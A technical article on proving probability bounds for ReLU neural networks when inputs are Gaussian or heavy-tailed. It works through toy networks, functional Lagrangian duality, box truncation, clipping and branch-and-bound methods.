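# Probabilistic verification of neural networks with unbounded input distributions

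## The verification problem and what unbounded and heavy-tailed inputs are

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves properties of a trained network, for example that adding a little noise to an image does not change a classifier's output. In probabilistic verification, the input is random and the aim is to prove a bound on the probability that the output meets some requirement. Engineers want such bounds for controllers that act on noisy measurements, and auditors want them for networks that decide on loans or job applications.

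Many of the tools for probabilistic verification come from an older problem in which every input lies in a finite box. No finite box contains all Gaussian noise, though a large one misses very little of it. Heavy-tailed distributions, which engineers use to model occasional extreme readings, leave a good deal of probability outside any box of reasonable size. Whether a guarantee still holds for unbounded inputs depends on how the verifier used the box.

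### Networks, requirements and violation probability

A feedforward ReLU network sends its input vector x through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to every coordinate:

h₀ = x, hₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ + bₖ).

The last layer performs only the multiplication and the addition. The number z that enters a ReLU is the pre-activation of that neuron.

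A requirement is a set of acceptable outputs. If one linear inequality defines this set, the inequality can become part of the network's last layer, as Wang and Tsiotras show in *BaB-prob* (2025). The network then has a single output, f(x), and the requirement is f(x) ≥ 0. For a random input X, the violation probability is P(f(X) < 0).

Some users want to know the probability that a requirement holds, while others want to know only whether that probability is at least some threshold, such as 0.999. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) also allows conditions that combine several probabilities. Its example is demographic parity, a fairness rule that requires the probability of a "yes" for members of a disadvantaged group, divided by the same probability for the advantaged group, to reach some threshold, commonly 0.8.

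Two networks are small enough to solve by hand, and both have the requirement that the output be at least 0. Network f has one neuron:

f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x − 1).

Its output is 3 up to x = 1 and 4 − x from there on, so f breaks its requirement exactly when x > 4. Network g has two neurons:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5.

The output of g is −0.5 for negative x, rises to 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 1, and stays there. It meets its requirement exactly when x ≥ 0.5. Far from the origin, f falls without limit, while g is constant.

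Worst-case verification checks whether the requirement holds at every point of a set. Boetius and colleagues define this set as a bounded box, although their probabilistic problem allows an infinite one. On the box [−3, 3], network f passes because its smallest value there is f(3) = 1. On [−3, 5] it fails, but this result doesn't show how often inputs exceed 4. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) criticize the yes/no answer for leaving out the proportion of inputs that violate the requirement. Over the whole real line, f fails however rarely the input exceeds 4.

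Boetius and colleagues report from earlier work that computing the exact probability is #P-complete even for uniformly distributed inputs, which places it among the hardest counting problems. They add that this result does not determine which instances a program can solve in practice. Most verifiers compute bounds on the probability rather than its exact value.

### Sound bounds and bounds with a stated confidence

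A verifier is sound if the bounds it produces are always true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since "the violation probability lies between 0 and 1" is a sound bound for every network. Boetius and colleagues start their algorithm from these bounds and then narrow them. A good verifier is also complete, or close to it, meaning that it eventually proves what is true. Soundness usually assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues leave floating-point rounding errors out of their proof, though they say an extension could cover them.

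The alternative is sampling, which means drawing many random inputs, running the network on each, counting the violations and computing a bound that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. That percentage describes how reliable the sampling procedure is, not how reliable the network is. If the procedure were repeated a thousand times with fresh samples, at most one of the bounds would be false, on average. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" and prefer sound methods for high-risk uses. Wang and Tsiotras concede that sampling has the strong advantage of working on arbitrary networks.

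A method that otherwise looks like a proof can also include a sampled step. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that estimates each neuron's range from samples, then uses those estimates to build linear bounds. The bounds are much tighter, but they hold only at the confidence level of the samples.

### Bound propagation

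Bound propagation computes limits on a network's output from limits on its input, layer by layer. The simplest version tracks an interval [l, u] for each value. An affine step with a positive weight maps l to the new lower end and u to the new upper end, and a negative weight swaps them. ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

On the box [−4, 4], the pre-activation x − 1 lies in [−5, 3], and both its ReLU and the output of f lie in [0, 3]. The lower limit of 0 proves the requirement on this box, and the output interval is exact here.

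For g on the same box, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 4] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 3], so interval arithmetic puts the output in [−3.5, 3.5]. This interval is sound but seven times as wide as the true range, [−0.5, 0.5], because its upper limit combines ReLU(x) = 4 with ReLU(x − 1) = 0, and no single x produces both.

Linear bound propagation keeps the link between the neurons. For every neuron it carries two affine functions of the input, one below the neuron's value and one above it. Affine steps cause no loss. At a ReLU with pre-activation z in [l, u] there are three cases. If l ≥ 0 the output is z, and if u ≤ 0 it is 0, so both of these are exact. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the bent curve between straight lines. The best upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

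ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The chord is a valid upper bound because ReLU is convex, and the chord of a convex function lies above the function. The lower bounds are ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. These two lines and the chord form a triangle, which *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) identifies as the convex hull of the curve, the tightest convex region that contains it. Fast propagation methods keep a single lower line αz, with an adjustable slope α between 0 and 1.

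The choice matters. On [−4, 4] the first neuron of g has the upper line (x + 4)/2 and the second has 3(x + 4)/8. Giving the first neuron the lower line 3x/8 yields

g(x) ≥ 3x/8 − 3(x + 4)/8 − 0.5 = −2,

and giving the second the lower line (x − 1)/2 yields g(x) ≤ 2 in the same way. The range shrinks from [−3.5, 3.5] to [−2, 2]. With the lower slope fixed at 0, the rule in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), the result on this example is no better than plain intervals.

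On a larger box [−R, R], with R above 1, the same calculation with the best slopes bounds g between −R/2 and R/2, although g stays within [−0.5, 0.5]. The bounds are loose because of the area between the straight lines and the ReLU curve, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the relaxation error. For a neuron with l = −R and u = R, this area is R², whatever the lower slope.

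If l stays fixed and u goes to infinity, the upper line tends to z − l, which is still a valid bound. If u stays fixed and l goes to minus infinity, the upper line tends to the constant u. If both bounds go to infinity in their respective directions, no linear upper bound exists, because the line would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above ReLU on the right and at most 0 to stay above it on the left.

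### Support and tails

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all its probability. It is bounded if it fits inside some finite box. The tail is the probability P(X > x), or P(X < −x) on the negative side, as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Some writers reserve the term for distributions with infinite variance. Under the wider definition, the log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite.

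Verification needs to treat four kinds of input distribution separately. The first has bounded support, like a uniform variable on [0, 1], so a finite box can contain every input and leave out no probability. The second has unbounded support and light tails, like the Gaussian. No finite box contains every input, but the probability outside the box shrinks extremely fast as the box grows. For a standard normal, P(X > x) is below e^(−x²/2) for every positive x.

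The next case is heavy tails with a finite variance. The Student t distributions are a convenient family of examples. They are bell curves with a parameter called the degrees of freedom. The mean exists above 1 degree of freedom, and the variance is finite above 2. At 3 degrees of freedom, the tail probability falls like 1/x³, so the mean and variance are finite but the average of |X|³ is not.

At 1 degree of freedom, the t distribution is the Cauchy distribution, whose tail probability falls only like 1/x. It has no mean, and the average of a thousand independent standard Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so averaging does not reduce the spread. Between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, so methods that need a finite variance fail there, but those that need only a mean can still work. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and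 colleagues, 2024) tests its sampling toolbox on a small ReLU network with four standard Cauchy inputs. The test requires the network's two-dimensional output to stay within 20,000 of the origin, a limit set high because of the heavy tails.

Unbounded inputs mostly come from models of noise. Sensor readings are the standard case, and Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) cite them as a motivation in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, along with the unpredictable behaviour of pedestrians around a self-driving car. Fazlyab and colleagues list data quantization, input preprocessing and background noise, although quantization error is bounded because rounding never changes a value by more than half a step. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to every input variable and remark that existing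 methods for computing output ranges can hardly handle it because its values are unbounded. Their benchmarks include an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a rocket lander, where the network's input is the state of a moving vehicle. If Gaussian disturbances push such a vehicle at every time step, its state also has unbounded support. Generative networks are another source of unbounded inputs, since many turn a vector of standard normal latent variables into an image.

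An 8-bit pixel value is a clear example of a bounded input because it always lies between 0 and 255. Adding Gaussian noise makes it unbounded, and clipping the result to the valid range restores the bound.

Every input is bounded in practice, since a real sensor saturates and a computer stores finite numbers. If a sensor's range is known and modest, the verifier can use it as the input box. The range of the number format is too large to be useful. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and on a box of that size the linear bounds above would place the output of g between −1.7 × 10³⁸ and 1.7 × 10³⁸.

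### Three inputs for f and g

Three distributions cover the unbounded cases. The first is the standard normal. The scaled t is a Student t variable with 3 degrees of freedom, which has variance 3, divided by √3 so that its variance is 1. The standard Cauchy completes the set. The heavy-tailed pair have tails in closed form:

scaled t: P(X > x) = 1/2 − (1/π)(arctan x + x/(1 + x²))

Cauchy: P(X > x) = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan x

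The violation probability of f is P(X > 4), and that of g is P(X < 0.5).

| Input | Mean | Variance | Violation probability of f | P(X > 10) | Violation probability of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.691 |
| Scaled t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.775 |
| Standard Cauchy | none | none | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.648 |

The normal and the scaled t have the same mean and variance, but f fails about 97 times as often under the scaled t. So a bound on f's failure probability that uses only the mean and variance cannot be lower than 3.1 × 10⁻³, even when the input is normal.

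The column for P(X > 10) shows that moving further out reduces the tail probability much less for heavy-tailed distributions than for the normal. Going from 4 to 10 divides the normal probability by about 4 × 10¹⁸, the scaled t probability by 15, and the Cauchy probability by 2.5.

The order changes for g, where the Cauchy input has the lowest violation probability. Because all three distributions are symmetric about 0, they differ here only in how much probability lies between 0 and 0.5. The scaled t has the most, because rare large values make up much of its variance and the bulk of the distribution is therefore narrower. It has 82% of its probability within 1 of the origin, compared with 68% for the normal and 50% for the Cauchy. The far tail has no special effect on g's violation probability because g's output is constant there.

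### Where boundedness enters a verifier

Boundedness can enter at four places, and f and g are enough to show each of them.

Some methods bound the violation by the worst case over all activations a layer can take. For f, the activation ReLU(x − 1) is unbounded over the real line. Berrada and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all input distributions are supported in one finite box.

Another is the relaxation error. A verifier that replaces an unstable ReLU with straight lines needs a finite bound on at least one side of the pre-activation to construct the upper line.

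Heavy tails also affect expectations, though less obviously, because an average may have no finite value even when every probability is well defined. Under the Cauchy input, the mean output of f is minus infinity, although f breaks its requirement in under 8% of cases. The mean output of g under the same input is about −0.14, which is finite because g is bounded.

Many verifiers partition the input region into finitely many boxes, decide each box separately and add up the probabilities. Finitely many bounded boxes cannot cover the real line, so either some box must be unbounded, or some probability lies outside all the boxes and the verifier has to account for it separately.

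## A verifier that requires bounded inputs: functional Lagrangian duality

Berrada and colleagues state as a numbered assumption that their verifier needs bounded inputs. They defend the assumption in one sentence and list it among their limitations. Their method, functional Lagrangian duality, splits the verification problem into one small problem per layer, so we can check which steps need a finite box.

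### A specification over a set of distributions

The network φ may itself be random. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights follow a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo dropout network switches off randomly chosen neurons each time it runs. The network maps an input distribution p₀ to an output distribution φ(p₀).

The user supplies a set P₀ of input distributions and a functional ψ, which is a rule that turns a whole distribution into a single number. The specification is

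ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in P₀.

To require a violation probability of at most 0.001, the user sets ψ to the probability of a negative output, minus 0.001. If P₀ contains only one distribution, this is the problem posed for f and g. A larger P₀ covers noise whose exact distribution is unknown. Other choices of ψ express requirements on averages, such as keeping a classifier's expected confidence low on unfamiliar images.

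The verifier looks for an upper bound on OPT, the largest value of ψ(φ(p₀)) over P₀. A bound of 0 or less proves the specification.

To find one, Berrada and colleagues treat the distribution of activations at every layer as an unknown. Write pₖ for the distribution at layer k, and πₖ(y | x) for the probability that the next layer produces y from x. The unknowns must satisfy

pₖ₊₁(y) = ∫ πₖ(y | x) pₖ(x) dx

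for every possible y.

### Multipliers that are functions

Lagrangian duality replaces a constraint in an optimization problem with a penalty for violating it. The penalty is the size of the violation times a number called the multiplier. Here each value of y has its own constraint and so its own multiplier. The multipliers for each layer form a function λₖ(y), which Berrada and colleagues call a functional multiplier.

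Without the constraints, the layers no longer depend on one another and the maximization splits into separate problems. At an intermediate layer the objective is linear in pₖ, so some best distribution puts all its probability on one point, and the verifier can search over points instead of distributions. If ψ is the expected value of some function c of the output, the resulting bound D(λ) is the sum of three parts:

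- the maximum over p₀ in P₀ of E[λ₁(X₁)];
- for each k from 1 to K − 1, the maximum over x of E[λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) | Xₖ = x] − λₖ(x);
- the maximum over y of c(y) − λ_K(y).

By weak duality, D(λ) ≥ OPT for any choice of the functions. To see why, take any p₀ in P₀ and let X₁, …, X_K be the activations it produces. Replacing each maximum over points with the average over these activations cannot increase the sum. Each E[λₖ(Xₖ)] then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave E[c(X_K)].

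The bound is exact when the multipliers satisfy λ_K = c and each earlier λₖ(x) is the expected value of λₖ₊₁ at the next layer, given activation x at layer k. All the terms except E[λ₁(X₁)] are then zero, and D(λ) = OPT. If c is 1 for outputs that violate the requirement and 0 for the rest, the optimal λₖ(x) is the probability that the network's output violates the requirement, given activation x at layer k.

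Computing the optimal multipliers is intractable in general, so the verifier uses a simpler family, such as the linear functions λ(x) = θᵀx, and adjusts θ by gradient descent. The maxima can be approximate during the descent, but the final evaluation has to be exact or an upper bound.

### The two assumptions and what the boxes do

Berrada and colleagues assume the following:

- A1: one finite box contains the support of every input distribution in P₀.
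- A2: each layer sends every point of its own finite box into the next layer's finite box with probability 1.

For a network with fixed weights, A2 follows from A1 because a continuous function is bounded on a finite box. Gaussian weights violate A2 even when the input is a single point, since a Gaussian weight times a nonzero number can be arbitrarily large.

With linear multipliers, each ReLU neuron contributes a term of the form

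max over z in [l, u] of a·ReLU(z) − θz,

where a depends on the multiplier of the next layer. The maximum lies at l, at u or at 0, so it is easy to compute. The paper does not work out what happens when the interval becomes the whole real line, but the condition is simple. The term stays finite on the right only if a ≤ θ, and on the left only if θ ≤ 0. If a is positive, no slope θ satisfies both, for the same reason that ReLU has no linear upper bound on the whole line.

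The last layer of a classifier has a similar problem. The softmax function turns the network's scores into class probabilities. The verifier maximizes a combination of softmax and a linear multiplier by trying each score at its lower limit, at its upper limit and in between, which makes 3ᵈ cases for d classes. If the scores can take any real value, there are no limits to try, and any nonzero linear multiplier makes the maximum infinite.

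Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that A2 can be restrictive. They suggest requiring only that each layer's output be bounded with high probability, which means accounting for the probability that an output falls outside the box. They suggest no relaxation for A1. In their limitations, they write that the approach handles only distributions with bounded support and that "alleviating this assumption would require further work".

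### Are network inputs bounded?

The paper defends A1 as "natural since the inputs to neural networks are bounded". This is true of the images in its experiments, but the argument is weaker for sensor noise, because a guarantee about noise refers to a model of the noise, and the usual models are unbounded.

One of their own noise models also allows a distribution that violates A1, the Gaussian. They name it as an example of zero-mean noise ω with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that E[exp(tω)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every real t.

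Most of the related literature on random inputs does not assume that inputs are bounded. Fazlyab and colleagues had already verified networks under Gaussian inputs in 2019. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (2022) describes the input set as potentially unbounded. Li and colleagues call Gaussian distributions the most popular noise models in practice, and Wang and Tsiotras compare their verifier with three others by adding Gaussian noise to correctly classified inputs. Kishida's *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) covers every distribution with a given mean and covariance, including heavy-tailed ones. A1 is a reasonable description of hardware, but it excludes most of the input distributions that other verifiers use.

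### A toy problem on a bounded interval

Berrada and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem with one random layer. The input X₀ has mean 0 and variance 1 and lies in [−1, 1]. Given X₀, the activation X₁ follows a normal distribution with mean X₀² and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. The goal is to bound E[exp(−X₁)] from above. A worst-case verifier uses only the range of X₁, so it would return 1, the value of exp(−X₁) at X₁ = 0.

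With a linear multiplier λ(x) = θx, the bound is

max over x in [0, 1] of (e⁻ˣ − θx), plus θE[X₁].

The function e⁻ˣ − θx is convex, so its maximum on [0, 1] is at an endpoint. It equals 1 at x = 0 and e⁻¹ − θ at x = 1. If the slope θ is positive, the maximum is still 1, and adding θE[X₁] makes the bound worse than 1. The best slope is negative, because decreasing θ from 0 lowers the bound until the function's values at the two endpoints are equal, at θ = e⁻¹ − 1 ≈ −0.632.

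The paper sets E[X₁] equal to E[X₀²] = 1 and obtains 1 − 0.632 ≈ 0.37. This is wrong because truncating a normal distribution to [0, 1] changes its mean. The only distribution on [−1, 1] with mean 0 and variance 1 takes the values −1 and 1 with probability one half each, so X₀² is always 1. A normal distribution centred at 1 and truncated to [0, 1] has mean 0.540, which gives a bound of 0.659. The exact value of E[exp(−X₁)] is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607, so 0.37 is not an upper bound. The error affects only the illustration, not the duality theorem or its proof.

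### The same problem on an unbounded interval

The calculations in the rest of this example are not in the paper. The input is the same as before, except that X₁ is truncated only from below, so it lies in [0, ∞). Its mean is now 1.288.

The slopes that would have helped are all negative, and for any negative θ, e⁻ˣ − θx grows without limit as x increases, so the bound is infinite. If θ is zero or positive, the maximum is 1, at x = 0, and the bound is 1 + 1.288θ. The best choice is therefore θ = 0, which gives the trivial bound of 1.

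The multiplier λ(x) = e⁻ˣ still works. It makes e⁻ˣ − λ(x) zero everywhere and gives the exact bound E[exp(−X₁)] = 0.360. The quadratic multiplier λ(x) = −0.766x + 0.168x² gives a bound of 0.398, which is nearly as good. It also slopes downwards at 0, but its square term eventually dominates, so e⁻ˣ − λ(x) never exceeds 1. Computing this bound requires only the mean and second moment of X₁.

| Multiplier | Bound for X₁ in [0, 1] | Bound for X₁ in [0, ∞) |
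|---|---|---|
| None (worst case) | 1 | 1 |
| Best linear | 0.659 | 1 |
| Best quadratic | 0.609 | 0.398 |
| e⁻ˣ (exact value) | 0.607 | 0.360 |

Weak duality holds in both columns. Linear multipliers fail on the unbounded interval because they are the wrong class of functions for it. The choice of multipliers also matters in distributionally robust optimization, which looks for decisions that perform well under every distribution in a set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026), the dual bound is finite only for multipliers that satisfy a certain condition, and strong duality still holds.

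Dropping the box around X₀ and keeping only its mean and variance raises the largest expected value from 0.360 to 0.523. Inputs that are almost always 0, with very rare large values to supply the variance, come arbitrarily close to this value. The multiplier e⁻ˣ still gives a bound of exactly 0.523, so the increase comes from the larger set of inputs rather than a loose bound.

### Expectations that do not exist

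On [0, ∞), a maximum became infinite although the mean of X₁ was finite. Heavy tails can do the opposite, and network f is an example. Let h = ReLU(X − 1), so that f violates its requirement when h > 3. The multiplier λ(h) = h/3 is 0 at h = 0 and at least 1 wherever there is a violation. The maximum of the violation indicator minus λ(h) is therefore 0, even though h has no upper limit. The dual bound is

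P(f(X) < 0) ≤ E[ReLU(X − 1)]/3,

which is Markov's inequality. It needs no box, and it gives 0.028 for the standard normal and 0.023 for the scaled t. Under the Cauchy input the expectation is infinite, and the only bound left is 1.

The failure is worse if the linear multiplier acts on X − 1, before the ReLU. Because X is Cauchy, X − 1 has no expectation, not even an infinite one. The proof of weak duality adds and subtracts that expectation, so the proof is no longer valid.

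Berrada and colleagues point out that linear and quadratic multipliers use only the first two moments of the input. To use more of the distribution, they add an exponential term to the linear multiplier at the first layer. On f, the purely exponential multiplier exp(γ(x − 4)) considerably improves the bound for the normal input. Its expectation under the normal is exp(γ²/2 − 4γ), which has a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at γ = 4. For the scaled t, the expectation of exp(γX) is infinite for every positive γ.

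| Multiplier for f | Standard normal | Scaled t | Standard Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in ReLU(x − 1) | 0.028 | 0.023 | infinite |
| Exponential in x | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | infinite | infinite |
| Violation indicator (exact value) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.078 |

A multiplier that grows faster needs a distribution with lighter tails for its expectation to be finite. A bounded multiplier has a finite expectation under every distribution. In the toy problem on [0, ∞), for example, the multiplier e⁻ˣ gives an exact value of about 0.28 when X₀ is standard Cauchy. For a violation probability, the optimal multipliers are always bounded because they are probabilities. The difficulty is computing their expectations. For the violation indicator, this means computing the violation probability itself.

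For network g, a linear multiplier on the output has a finite expectation under the Cauchy input, but no slope gives a bound below 1 because g's mean output is negative under all three inputs.

### The experiments of 2021

Berrada and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers that were not trained to be easy to verify. Two of their three tasks have random networks and worst-case inputs, where an adversary may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. A1 holds automatically in such tasks.

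One of these tasks was to detect unfamiliar images. A dropout network trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection had to give low confidence to images from CIFAR-100, even after changes of up to 0.001 per pixel. The measure was the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. For the largest network, bound propagation certified an AUC of 0%, and the functional Lagrangian raised this to 29%. An attack on the same network reduced its AUC to 67%, so the true worst-case value lies between 29% and 67%. Scoring images at random would give 50%, so the 29% guarantee is too weak to show that the detector is useful.

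The robustness task used Bayesian networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and changes of up to 0.025 per pixel, the method raised the share of test images with a certified correct classification from 60.2% to 74.6%. The gain was smallest for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, from 39.4% to 42.4% with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel. In both cases, the method added about 520 seconds to the baseline's running time of 16 seconds.

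The experimenters truncated the Gaussian weights at three standard deviations to satisfy A2, so the percentages apply to the truncated networks. In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) calculate that this truncation keeps only 0.1% of the weight distribution for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, and the MNIST networks are much larger.

Only the remaining task had random inputs. It required the network to keep its confidence low on unfamiliar images under any noise that was sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.1 and at most 0.04 per pixel. The certified AUC was 5.4% with bound propagation, 5.6% with linear multipliers, and 23.2% with linear-exponential multipliers.

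This result is weaker evidence about noise tails than it appears. By Hoeffding's lemma, any zero-mean noise within ±0.04 is already sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.04, so the tail condition with σ = 0.1 does not exclude any zero-mean noise within the box. The improvement probably comes from the assumption that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Independent errors tend to cancel, and an exponential multiplier can account for this while a linear one cannot.

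### Removing the box around the weights

Adams and colleagues later removed A2 for Bayesian networks with Gaussian weights. Their algorithm, BNN-DP, bounds the expected output. It works backwards from the last layer and defines Vₖ(z) as the expected final output when layer k has activation z. The recursion is the same as the one for the optimal multipliers, although the paper derives it from dynamic programming.

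Since Vₖ is too complicated to compute exactly, BNN-DP encloses it between simpler functions. Adams and colleagues observe that a single affine function is too loose on an unbounded set, as in the toy problem, so they use piecewise affine functions. A main box holds most of the probability and can be split further, and everything outside it forms one more region. The bound in that outer region relies on Gaussian tails shrinking faster than a linear function grows, so the method accounts for all of the probability.

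Their comparison also shows that the functional Lagrangian bounds depend strongly on the size of the box. For a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons, trained on a noisy sine curve, truncating the weights at one standard deviation gave an output interval of [−1.68, 0.59]. At three standard deviations the interval was [−7.07, 9.31], about seven times as wide. BNN-DP's bounds were tighter than either, although they cover the entire weight distribution.

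BNN-DP still requires the inputs to lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set, so it keeps A1. Its treatment of the outer region is also specific to Gaussian weights. If the weights were Cauchy, a linear function of them would have no expectation, so the tail argument would fail.

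## Cutting the input down to a box that holds almost all the probability

A verifier that needs bounded inputs can still handle Gaussian noise if the user supplies a finite box that contains the noise with high probability. This step is called truncation, and the probability δ that the input falls outside the box is called the remainder mass. On the box [−3, 3], δ is 0.0027 for the standard normal, 0.014 for the scaled t and 0.205 for the standard Cauchy.

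Papers tend to describe truncation in a single sentence that doesn't specify what happens to inputs outside the box. The guarantee depends on whether truncation removes these inputs from the distribution, keeps them as an undecided case, or moves them to the edge of the box.

### What happens to the inputs outside the box

Conditioning on the box removes the inputs outside it and divides the density inside by the box's probability, 1 − δ, so that the density again integrates to 1. The verifier then proves a statement about a different random input, one that always lies in the box.

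A verifier can also keep the original distribution. It then analyzes only the inputs inside the box, so the probability δ outside the box becomes part of the gap between its lower and upper bounds.

Clipping replaces any input that lies outside the box with the nearest point in the box before it reaches the network. This leaves the distribution of the raw input unchanged but adds a layer to the front of the network.

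For the standard Cauchy input and the box [−3, 3], the violation probabilities come out as follows.

| Treatment of the outside | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the box | 0 | 0.686 |
| Outside left undecided | 0 to 0.205 | 0.545 to 0.750 |
| Clipping to the box | 0 | 0.648 |
| Original system (exact value) | 0.078 | 0.648 |

Network f violates its requirement only for inputs above 4, so conditioning and clipping both remove every violation. For g, conditioning removes equal probability from the two tails. Because most inputs violate g's requirement, violations then make up a larger share of the remaining inputs.

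### Correcting a conditional result

Let p be the violation probability given that the input lies in the box, and q the violation probability given that it lies outside. The overall violation probability is

P = (1 − δ)p + δq.

Nothing is known about q except that it lies between 0 and 1, so

(1 − δ)p ≤ P ≤ (1 − δ)p + δ.

For g under the Cauchy input, this turns the conditional value 0.686 into the interval from 0.545 to 0.750. Leaving the region outside the box undecided gives the same interval. If the verifier has only bounds on p, the lower bound replaces p on the left side and the upper bound replaces it on the right.

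The upper limit is never smaller than δ, so proving that a network fails at most once in a million inputs requires a box with a remainder below 10⁻⁶, even if the network never fails inside the box. For f and the normal input, the box [−3, 3] gives an upper limit of 0.0027 on P, which is 85 times the exact value.

### Expectations need a finite moment

An outside input can change a probability by no more than its own weight. It can change an expectation by much more, because the output there may be very large. If Y is the network's output,

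E[Y] = (1 − δ)E[Y | X in the box] + E[Y·1(X outside the box)],

where 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Hölder's inequality limits the last term for any r > 1:

|E[Y·1(X outside the box)]| ≤ (E|Y|ʳ)^(1/r) · δ^(1 − 1/r).

The bound is useful only if a finite upper limit on the r-th moment E|Y|ʳ is known. With r = 2, the error is at most √(E[Y²]·δ).

For Y = ReLU(X − 1) under the scaled t, the second moment is at most 0.5, because Y² never exceeds X² and is 0 for negative X. If the box leaves out probability δ = 10⁻⁵, the error in the mean is therefore at most 0.0022. The exact error is 0.00026, which is still 26 times δ.

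Under the Cauchy input, ReLU(X − 1) has no finite moment of order r > 1. The mean output of f, conditional on the input lying in [−R, R], is 2.57 for R = 10, 1.16 for R = 1,000 and −1.04 for R = 1,000,000, and it falls without limit as the box grows. The output of g is bounded, so the region outside the box contributes at most 0.5δ to its mean under any input distribution.

### Clipping changes the system

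Clipping to [−3, 3] replaces x by c(x) = min(max(x, −3), 3). This moves all the probability above 3 to the single point 3, which becomes an atom (a point with positive probability). Its probability is 0.00135 under the normal, 0.0069 under the scaled t and 0.102 under the Cauchy. In several dimensions, the faces of the box receive positive probability and the corners become atoms.

A verifier that integrates a density over small boxes assigns zero probability to the faces, so it loses all of δ. It can avoid this by measuring each outermost box under the original distribution as if the box extended outward to infinity. For example, if the clipping box ends at 3, the probability that c(X) lies in [2, 3] is P(X ≥ 2).

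If the inputs to f are clipped, f never violates its requirement, because its smallest output is then f(3) = 1. This guarantee is valid for a device that clips its readings, as image software does with pixel values. If only the verifier clips, the guarantee doesn't apply to the deployed system, which receives unclipped inputs.

The clipped and original systems agree inside the box, so their violation probabilities differ by at most δ. The difference is 0.078 for f with the Cauchy input and zero for g, because g is constant beyond both ends of the box.

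### A larger box is not always better

A larger box has a smaller remainder but gives bound propagation a wider range to cover. Consider a single pass of linear bound propagation for f on [−B, B], without any splitting. The upper line for the ReLU gives

f(x) ≥ 3 − (B − 1)(x + B)/(2B),

and the right side is at least 0 for x up to 6B/(B − 1) − B. The pass proves the requirement to the left of that point. The verifier has to count the rest of the box, and everything outside it, as possible violations.

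| Half-width B | Standard normal | Scaled t | Standard Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.014 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0062 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.0062 | 0.013 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.939 |
| Exact violation probability | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0031 | 0.078 |

The best half-width is B = 4 for all three inputs. At that width the bound is exactly twice the true value because it also counts the left tail, which is harmless. Branch and bound over infinite regions would remove this factor of two, because it uses pieces that extend to minus infinity. With B = 10 the bound is nearly useless, even though hardly any normal inputs lie outside the box, but splitting the box into smaller pieces makes up for this loss.

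### Regression trees that look for safe and unsafe boxes

Li and colleagues split the input space. They start from a bounded region that holds more than 99.999% of a Gaussian, so δ is below 10⁻⁵, and repeat four steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the most probability.
2. Draw sample points in it, by default half from the Gaussian and half uniformly, and run the network on them. If some outputs meet the requirement and others break it, prefer the samples whose outputs lie close to the limit.
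3. Fit a regression tree to the samples. Each leaf of the tree is a smaller box.
4. Check every leaf with CROWN, a linear bound propagation method. Label the leaf safe, unsafe or undecided.

The samples only determine where to cut. The proof for each box comes from CROWN, so an unrepresentative sample makes the method slower without making its result false.

The method outputs an interval for the probability that the requirement holds. The lower end L is the total probability of the safe boxes, and the upper end U is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes. These probabilities are computed under the original Gaussian, without dividing by 1 − δ. Inputs outside the start region count toward neither total, so the interval is valid however the network behaves there.

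Its width is

U − L = (probability of the undecided boxes) + δ.

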